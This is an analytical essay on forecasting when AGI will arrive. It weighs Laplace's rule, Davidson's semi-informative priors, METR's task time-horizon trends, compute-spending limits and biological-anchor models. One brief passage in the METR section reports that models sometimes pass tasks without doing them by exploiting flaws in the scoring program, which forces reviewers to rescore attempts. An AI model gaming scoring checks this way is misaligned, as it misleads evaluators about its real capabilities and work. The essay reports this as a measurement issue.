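Models' progress in mathematics doesn't test the prediction about data, because a model can improve without learning from less data. Benson-Tilsen later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data. He had in mind a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age forty. If that model matched a flagship LLM of 2025, he would be wrong. He said in advance that training the small model on the internal workings of a large one would not count, because the large model would already have been trained on the much larger dataset.

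## What can base rates say without a theory of intelligence?

Someone who can't tell whether AI needs one more idea or five can still look at the historical record. Researchers have been trying to build a general AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and by most definitions they haven't succeeded. Other ambitious research projects have also lasted decades, and some of them succeeded. Forecasters call such evidence the outside view. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with the inside view, which relies on understanding the details of the problem.

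### Laplace's rule

The crudest method is to divide successes by attempts. Seventy years of AI research have not produced AGI, so this method gives AGI zero chance of ever arriving, just as it would have given the aeroplane zero chance in 1902.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AGI, each year is a trial and p is the chance that researchers succeed that year.

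For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + k failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Someone who has already seen n failures should therefore expect another k with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of success within the next k years is whatever remains:

k / (n + k + 1)

At the end of 2026, seventy years will have passed since 1956. The rule then gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI in the following ten years. It also gives a median wait of n + 1 years, or 71 years, which puts the median date at 2097.

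But someone could just as well start counting in 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest and much of the field switched to deep learning. Then n is 14, the chance over the next ten years is 10/25, or 40%, and the median is 2041.

Both forecasts apply the same rule to the same absence of AGI, and differ only in whether they count the failures before 2012 as evidence about the chances now. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, defines the right starting date as one before which failure is very weak evidence about later success. He considers 1650, around when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, for the first digital computer; and 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. With those dates, Laplace's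 rule now gives a 3%, 11% and 27% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The length of a trial, by contrast, hardly matters here. Counting from 1956 in months instead of years changes the answer from 12.3% to 12.5%.

Choosing the starting date therefore requires the kind of theory that the method was supposed to avoid. Starting in 2012 makes sense if deep learning is the route to AGI and earlier work mostly wasn't, which is close to what Demski and Benson-Tilsen were arguing about. Someone who thinks the crucial idea is still missing could say that the count hasn't started. With n = 0, the rule would give a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, so the person with the least faith in current methods would have the earliest forecast.

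That absurd result comes from assuming that every value of p is equally likely, which gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year. Under it, researchers at Dartmouth should have been 91% sure of AGI by 1966, and anyone who started counting in 2012 should have been 91% sure of it by 2022. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. That guess ignores what we know about buildings, just as the assumption about p ignores what we know about ambitious research, which rarely succeeds in its first year.

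### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50%. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one letter a year, reporting how much time, research and computing power has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI by the end of 2036.

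The most important input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If we write it as 1/N, the chance of success in the next k years after n failures becomes

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For larger values, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 years. Davidson's best guess for the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, is 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Starting at 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying.

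A second input, which Davidson calls the number of *virtual successes*, controls how quickly failures change the forecast. The name comes from Laplace's rule, which works as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and a hundred failures follow. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which Davidson thinks is too small a change, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1100, which he thinks is too large. He settles on one, or perhaps a half, and the formula above assumes one.

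With 1/300 and a 1956 start, his answer for 2036 was 4%. The same formula gives 2.6% at the end of 2026, mostly because six of the sixteen years have passed. Counting from 2012 instead gives 3.1%. The starting date, which moved Laplace's answer from 12% to 40%, makes almost no difference here, because someone who thought AGI might take three centuries learns little from either fourteen or seventy years of failure.

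The result now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which is hard to estimate. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* argued that a "first trial" at AGI isn't clearly defined, let alone something with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't literally a series of independent attempts, but says the formula can be read as a direct guess about how much total effort AGI will take. He adds that a differently shaped curve with the same inputs would probably change his result by less than a factor of two. This is a decent defence of the formula, but it doesn't help with choosing N.

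### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total research done on AI so far and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. (A doubling is about seventy such increases.) He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI needs. If he instead gave each researcher-year the same chance of success, exponential growth in the number of researchers would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, which would be far too confident.

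For research, he compares AI's growth with the growth he would expect of a typical field. Peer-reviewed AI papers had grown 11.4% a year over two decades, while American research as a whole had grown 4.3% a year. AI therefore gets more trials each year than a typical field, which doubles his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

To include computing power, he had to convert it into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. His starting point in 2020 was GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and \$4.6 million to train. He assumed that computation would become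 a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost either \$100 million or \$100 billion. The computation used in the largest run would then grow about 2,200-fold or 2.2 million-fold, which gave chances of 7% or 13%. Comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain does by age thirty, raised his central estimate for this version to 15%.

Davidson then averaged the three versions, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18% for 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the 10% point of the same distribution at about 2044 and the median beyond 2100. Davidson also calculated that if no AGI had arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

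Training runs have grown enormously since GPT-3, but this doesn't necessarily raise the compute-based estimate, because forecasters already expected growth. Companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, but if these have grown a thousandfold, that is a bit over threefold a year, slightly slower than Demski expected up to 2030. Measured in doublings, it would already be nine-tenths of the growth that Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for the whole period to 2036, so his more aggressive scenario looks much closer to the truth.

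But growth that has already happened without producing AGI counts as failed trials, and only future growth can raise the chance. After that thousandfold increase, Davidson's main compute version gives about 2% by 2036 if the largest run grows another tenfold, 6% if it grows another thousandfold, and 9% if it grows another hundred-thousandfold. The failures since 2020 hardly reduce these figures, which are modest because much of the growth Davidson was counting on has already happened. If spending on training stops rising around 2030, the yearly chance in this version will drop.

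The calculation also leaves out any improvement in AI capabilities that came from the extra computing power. If a company trained a model a thousand times larger, Davidson's isolated forecaster would receive the same information whether the model proved new theorems or was no better than its predecessor.

### Which past cases count?

Davidson based his first-trial probability on four *reference classes*, sets of past cases that he treated as similar to AGI. The table applies each to the ten years after 2026, using his formula with calendar years as trials.

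| Past cases | First-year chance | Next ten years, from 1956 | Next ten years, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% | 40% |
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020, upper limit | 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 5% | 7% |
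| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% | 5% |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 3% | 3% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Davidson considers ambitious research goals the most relevant class, because a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build AGI. He lists eleven such goals that researchers achieved, in a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered his conservative estimate. Even within this one class, his estimates for the first year differ by a factor of sixty.

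Mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. But Davidson considers this the least informative class, because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. The rate also comes from a time when only people were proving conjectures, and OpenAI's results of autumn 2026 suggest it may not hold for much longer.

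Technologies under heavy investment provide a check in the other direction. If AGI gets a high chance because well-funded researchers are working on it, other technologies with similar backing should get one too. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, gave the examples of mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had a similar worry. He supposed that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade. He therefore capped the first-year chance at about 1/100, though he put little trust in the exact figure.

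His reviewers proposed different classes. One was ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, most of which nobody has achieved. Another was the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. AGI belongs to all of these classes, and no statistical rule determines which one to use. People will choose based on what they already think of AGI, comparing it to teleportation if they find it outlandish or to flight if they find it a normal engineering goal, so the base rate will reflect their existing opinion.

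Davidson uses several weak reference classes together and takes none of them literally. He says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. With a 1956 start, that disagreement alone puts the chance for the next ten years anywhere from about 1% to about 6%. This approach is sensible, but averaging four classes can't correct for a relevant class that nobody thought of, or for an included class that doesn't belong.

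Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" far beyond this kind of counting to include analogies, extrapolated trends, corrections for bias, deference to other people, and a general suspicion of anything that sounds weird. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. His advice matters here because reference-class forecasting got its good reputation from cases with many close comparisons, such as an insurer looking at thousands of similar drivers. Davidson has eleven successful research goals and perhaps two technologies with an impact anything like AGI's, so using "the outside view" for both his method and the insurer's makes his look better supported than it is. Davidson himself describes his arguments about the first-trial probability as fairly weak.

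### Late, early or just uncertain?

Researchers' long failure to build AGI can't support a very low probability that it will arrive soon, though some people conclude from it that AGI must be far off. Davidson shows this even for someone who counts from 5000 BC on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. If we weight each year by how much technological progress or economic growth it brought, all the years before 1956 amount to only about 140 to 220 modern years of trying. A 1% chance of AGI by 2036 therefore has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

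A better argument for late dates starts from the assumption that AGI needs three separate breakthroughs, which researchers have sought since 1956 without success. When Davidson was writing, Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three was 0.8%. But like Benson-Tilsen's low number, this result depends on knowing that several breakthroughs are still missing, and it also assumes that solving one wouldn't help with the others. If we know only that AGI takes several breakthroughs, and not how many researchers have already made, the chance goes up slightly. If we hold the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, Davidson's 4.2% becomes 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success becomes less likely and later success more likely.

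The argument for early dates relies on the growth of the field. If each researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success, Laplace's rule gives even odds that AGI arrives by the time total research doubles. At 11.4% growth a year, that takes about six and a half years. Another commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached the same conclusion with a stranger argument. If the number of people thinking about AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever think about them will do so during the last doubling, so anyone who thinks about them should expect AGI to arrive soon.

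Neither version is convincing. The first again relies on Laplace's even odds, and also ignores that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The second would have led to the same conclusion in every earlier period when interest in AI was growing, and it assumes that interest won't level off for a century before anyone succeeds. The milder point that Karnofsky took from Davidson's work still holds. AI has a short history and investment in it is rising quickly, so an early arrival shouldn't come as a great surprise. He used the result to argue about who has the burden of proof, and it can't support much more than that.

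That leaves a wide spread, as Benson-Tilsen's argument from ignorance also did. Someone who doesn't know whether a job will take thirty years or three thousand can't reasonably put most of their probability on one decade, or rule out the next one. But a wide distribution can be centred almost anywhere. Laplace's rule from 2012 and Davidson's central estimate both give very wide distributions, with medians in 2041 and beyond 2100 respectively. Davidson's estimate is the better starting point, because Laplace's rule would have failed so badly in 2012. Davidson's approach supports a chance between 1% and the low teens for the next ten years, probably in the lower half of that range.

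Davidson never meant this to be anyone's final view. His isolated forecaster doesn't know that ChatGPT exists. Raising a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 to 50% would require evidence nineteen times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Raising it to 20% would require evidence about five times as likely.

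## How far can capability trends be extrapolated?

Davidson's base rates leave out what AI can already do. Most people with short timelines start from current capabilities, especially METR's chart of time horizons. If horizons keep doubling every few months, AI will soon be doing software tasks that take people a month. Whether it will then be anywhere near AGI depends on what the chart measures.

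### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It begins with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a skilled person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A middling task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer can score every task.

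METR then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which excludes about half the attempts on tasks longer than a minute. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the decline:

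p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. For each model, the fit estimates β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls with task length, and h, the length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

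Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days over 2019–2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the slope hardly changes.

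METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR also cautions that a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at anything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

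### From twelve hours to a working year

Newer data show faster growth. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 and measured the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure but wrongly attributes it to the original chart.

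Some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new tasks gave 131 days, with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

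In March METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The 89-day figure predates the correction, so it is probably a little too short. The effect on any forecast date is small, because a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks if horizons double every four months.

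METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, and since 2 to the power 3.8 is 13.9, that takes 3.8 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. The three doubling times then give these dates:

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months, January 2027 | 22 months, December 2027 |
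| Four months | 15 months, May 2027 | 30 months, August 2028 |
| 207 days | 26 months, April 2028 | 50 months, April 2030 |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the time horizon to reach one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three dates in the table are earlier because Opus 4.6 was already well above their trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's lines to the same two horizon lengths and rightly calls the resulting dates an extrapolation.

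The starting point of 12 hours is very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is 3.7 doublings wide, about the same as the distance from 12 hours to a work-month. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

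Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR's reviewers check suspicious attempts and may rescore them. In June 2026, METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the cheating.

METR's latest update appeared on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

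### Which horizon would be AGI?

The table gives dates for horizons, not for AGI. Nobody knows how long a horizon AGI needs, and this affects the forecast more than the doubling time does. If one person thinks a work-month is enough and another thinks it takes a whole career of 80,000 hours, then at four months a doubling, the first expects AGI in May 2027 and the second in May 2030. At 207 days a doubling, their dates are five years apart. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 207 days moves the work-month date by only 15 months.

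Those figures also assume that some horizon is long enough. One could argue that a person who spends a year on a research project has to learn on the job, change plans and have new ideas, so an AI that completes year-long projects must be able to do the same. METR's definition supports this argument a little, because it requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But the original tasks had to come with clear instructions and a scoring program, which excludes projects where the hardest part is deciding what to work on. A model could therefore reach a one-year horizon on such tasks and still lack what Benson-Tilsen says is missing.

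Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written in May 2025, argued against taking the chart as proof of AGI within five years. It said the chart showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. The chart still shows little about AGI, but the case against the most aggressive forecasts is weaker now because horizons have since grown faster than the line the article discussed.

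Demski has a reason to care about software horizons even if they are weak evidence about general intelligence. He got the idea from *AI 2027* that AI needn't advance evenly. If the abilities needed for AI research keep improving, AI can speed up that research, and the other abilities can catch up later. On this view, the relevant horizon is the one at which AI can run AI research. Nobody knows that horizon either, but METR's tasks are at least in the right field.

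We also don't know what success rate is required. An employee who fails half the time is not much use, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. That is two to two and a half doublings, so at four months a doubling, models would reach a given horizon at 80% success eight to ten months after reaching it at 50%. Higher standards shorten the horizon much more. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes.

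Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler curve, on which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. On this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR says it can't measure 99% horizons accurately, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But it found nearly the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%, and expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

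Finally, a tenfold increase in the horizon may not always be the same amount of progress. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to half an hour was much easier than going from half an hour to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so a trend line that starts there includes this easy stretch. But that stretch can't explain the more recent growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, in the nine months to November 2025, the horizon in METR's January table went from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

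### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or irreversible mistakes, and a computer has to be able to score the result. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small group of people, largely from its own circles.

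Witkin is right about the tasks, but "almost nothing" goes too far. If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time is unaffected. Even a tenfold error moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. METR has measured one such factor. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained that code, and AI did about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times. A 12-hour horizon may therefore correspond to tasks that take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

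This defence works only if the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy work stays about the same. To check this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. However, even the messiest of these tasks were tidy enough for a computer to score.

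Better evidence now comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents complete its researchers' actual tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success depended heavily on the type of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

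The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a very different conclusion from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. If that gap were constant, AI's performance on real work would trail the chart by about five doublings, or roughly 20 months. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

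Both conclusions can be correct. If we fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates in March, and then to the two in October, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. That is not far from METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The pattern still makes sense if agents often fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or broken tools, since those failures would keep even short tasks below 80%. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

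The horizon that matters depends on the milestone. A company that wants to replace an employee needs AI that is highly reliable on whatever tasks come up. A researcher who can easily check results can let an agent try ten times and keep the best attempt, so a 50% horizon may be enough. This is one reason to expect AI to speed up the parts of AI research with easily checked results well before it can do most people's jobs.

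METR's November update tested that kind of judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This progress isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

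### Trusting a trend without knowing its cause

Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies extrapolating from AI's recent successes. Sometimes a good record is enough. People predicted the tides from past tides long before anyone could explain them. When the mechanism behind a trend is unknown, the trend deserves more trust if it has continued through changes in circumstances, if people have used it to make correct predictions, and if the extrapolation is short compared with the record.

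The horizon trend does fairly well by these standards. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about 14 doublings, while companies changed their training methods twice. Someone who knew nothing else could treat each doubling as a trial and apply Laplace's rule, which gives a 79% chance of four more doublings, enough to reach a work-month, and a 68% chance of seven more. These figures are as crude as the rule's other results, and the rule doesn't cover how long the doublings will take.

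Forecasts based on the trend have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up. About a month later, she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why this was too low. But these forecasts have only been tested on the kind of tasks METR can measure, so their record supports extrapolating to similar tasks and is much weaker evidence about choosing a research direction.

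Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. Someone who sees the water rising steadily can expect it to overflow without knowing its source. Benson-Tilsen replied that the source has run dry. We can also see how high a real dam is, but nobody knows how far AI must progress to reach AGI. So even if progress continues, the comparison is much better evidence that AGI will arrive eventually than that it will arrive by 2030.

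Benson-Tilsen's reply has been a poor forecast for software. Training on human writing could improve models only up to a point, but the time horizon grew faster once companies added training on checkable problems. Gains from this newer training may also run into a limit. While it used only a small part of the computing budget, companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicts a slowdown for this reason and outlines a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. It will be hard to tell whether that has happened, because METR's tasks measure the strongest models poorly.

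### When computing power grows more slowly

Demski and many other forecasters expect the growth of computing power to slow around 2028–2030. This growth can't go on for long because training runs would become too expensive. If the largest run cost \$1 billion today and the cost tripled every year, it would reach \$81 billion in four years and \$2.2 trillion in seven, which is more than most countries produce in a year.

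The date is much less certain than the slowdown. In this example, a company that could raise at most \$10 billion for a training run would reach its limit around the end of 2028, and one that could raise \$100 billion would reach it about two years later. Investors' willingness to pay that much depends on what AI earns in the meantime, so better AI would postpone the limit and a disappointing year could bring it forward. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow growth before funding does. A slowdown around 2028–2030 is a reasonable guess, but saying it must happen in those years is too strong.

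Effective computing power would keep growing after spending reached its limit, because chips would still get cheaper and algorithms would still improve. As a rough guide, Davidson's figures imply that cheaper chips add about 0.4 doublings of effective computing power a year and better algorithms about 0.8. Tripling spending every year adds another 1.6, for a total of 2.8 doublings a year. If spending stopped growing, the total would fall to 1.2. If horizons double at a rate proportional to this total, doublings that took four months would then take about nine.

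Such a slowdown matters most to people who already expect slow progress. If it began in January 2029, it would delay an 80,000-hour horizon from May 2030 to early 2032 assuming four-month doublings, and from April 2033 to the end of 2038 assuming 207-day doublings. Anyone who thinks a work-month horizon is enough for AGI can ignore the slowdown, because even the slowest trend in the table reaches that horizon by April 2028.

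AI's contribution to research could make up for some of the lost growth. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), it found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, progress depends less on ever larger training runs than the calculation above assumes.

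Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A limit on computing power could also slow AI-assisted research, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and will need more of it if AI produces more ideas.

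## What do forecasting models add when their inputs are guesses?

To get from METR's trend to a date for AGI, a forecaster has to guess how long a horizon AGI needs, how fast computing power will grow and how much AI will speed up its own development. A forecasting model combines guesses like these by explicit calculation. The forecaster usually gives each guess a range, and a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing new values from the ranges each time. This procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of dates. That distribution can look just like one estimated from data, even if hardly any data went into it.

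### Biological anchors

The most important input to early forecasts was an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Forecasters predicted human-level AI for the year when computers would do as much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists some of their dates. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001.

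Ajeya Cotra refined the method in 2020 in a report for Open Philanthropy, which people usually call *biological anchors*. Instead of asking how fast a brain runs, she asked how much computation it would take to train a system like it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a biological process as the anchor and estimate how much computation it involves.
2. Project companies' *effective compute* for each future year, which is the size of the largest training run multiplied by a factor for better algorithms.
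3. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the anchor.

The report's median was 2050, for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

The anchors are extremely far apart. One is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, very roughly 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, very roughly 10⁴¹. The gap is 56 doublings. By the rough figures used earlier, effective compute doubles 2.8 times a year while spending on training triples annually, and 1.2 times a year once spending levels off, so closing the gap would take between 20 and 47 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets, and no measurement determines the weights.

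Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, objected that the anchors carry no information, because brains, evolution and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount another needs. He slightly overstates this. The brain shows that some way of learning can reach general intelligence with about 10²⁴ operations, at least once evolution has shaped the brain, and evolution shows that even blind search can get there with about 10⁴¹. But GPT-3's training run already used about a third of the lower figure, and companies have since trained far larger models without reaching AGI. The remaining range is compatible with AGI next year or in the 2060s.

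The AI Futures Project thinks this family of forecasts has a surprisingly good track record compared with what most people would have said at the time. That is generous, because Moravec's first date passed long ago and the other dates haven't arrived, so they can't count as successes yet. The forecasters deserve credit for seeing early that growth in computing power would matter so much, but the same basic method gave them widely different dates (2010, 2029, 2040 and 2050).

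Davidson later extended the method to include AI's own contribution to research. With the inputs he chose, his model predicted AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed, and the newer figures bring his median down to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because he kept his assumptions about growth separate from his assumptions about the brain, anyone could see that the growth assumptions were wrong and by how much, but nobody can yet check whether the brain was the right basis for the estimate.

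### The model behind *AI 2027*

By 2025 the AI Futures Project thought that benchmark trends were a better guide than the brain to how much effective compute AGI needs. The model it published with *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AI safety podcast interview, Lifland says that a company would be just as happy with this AI as with thirty copies of each of its human coders, all working thirty times as fast.

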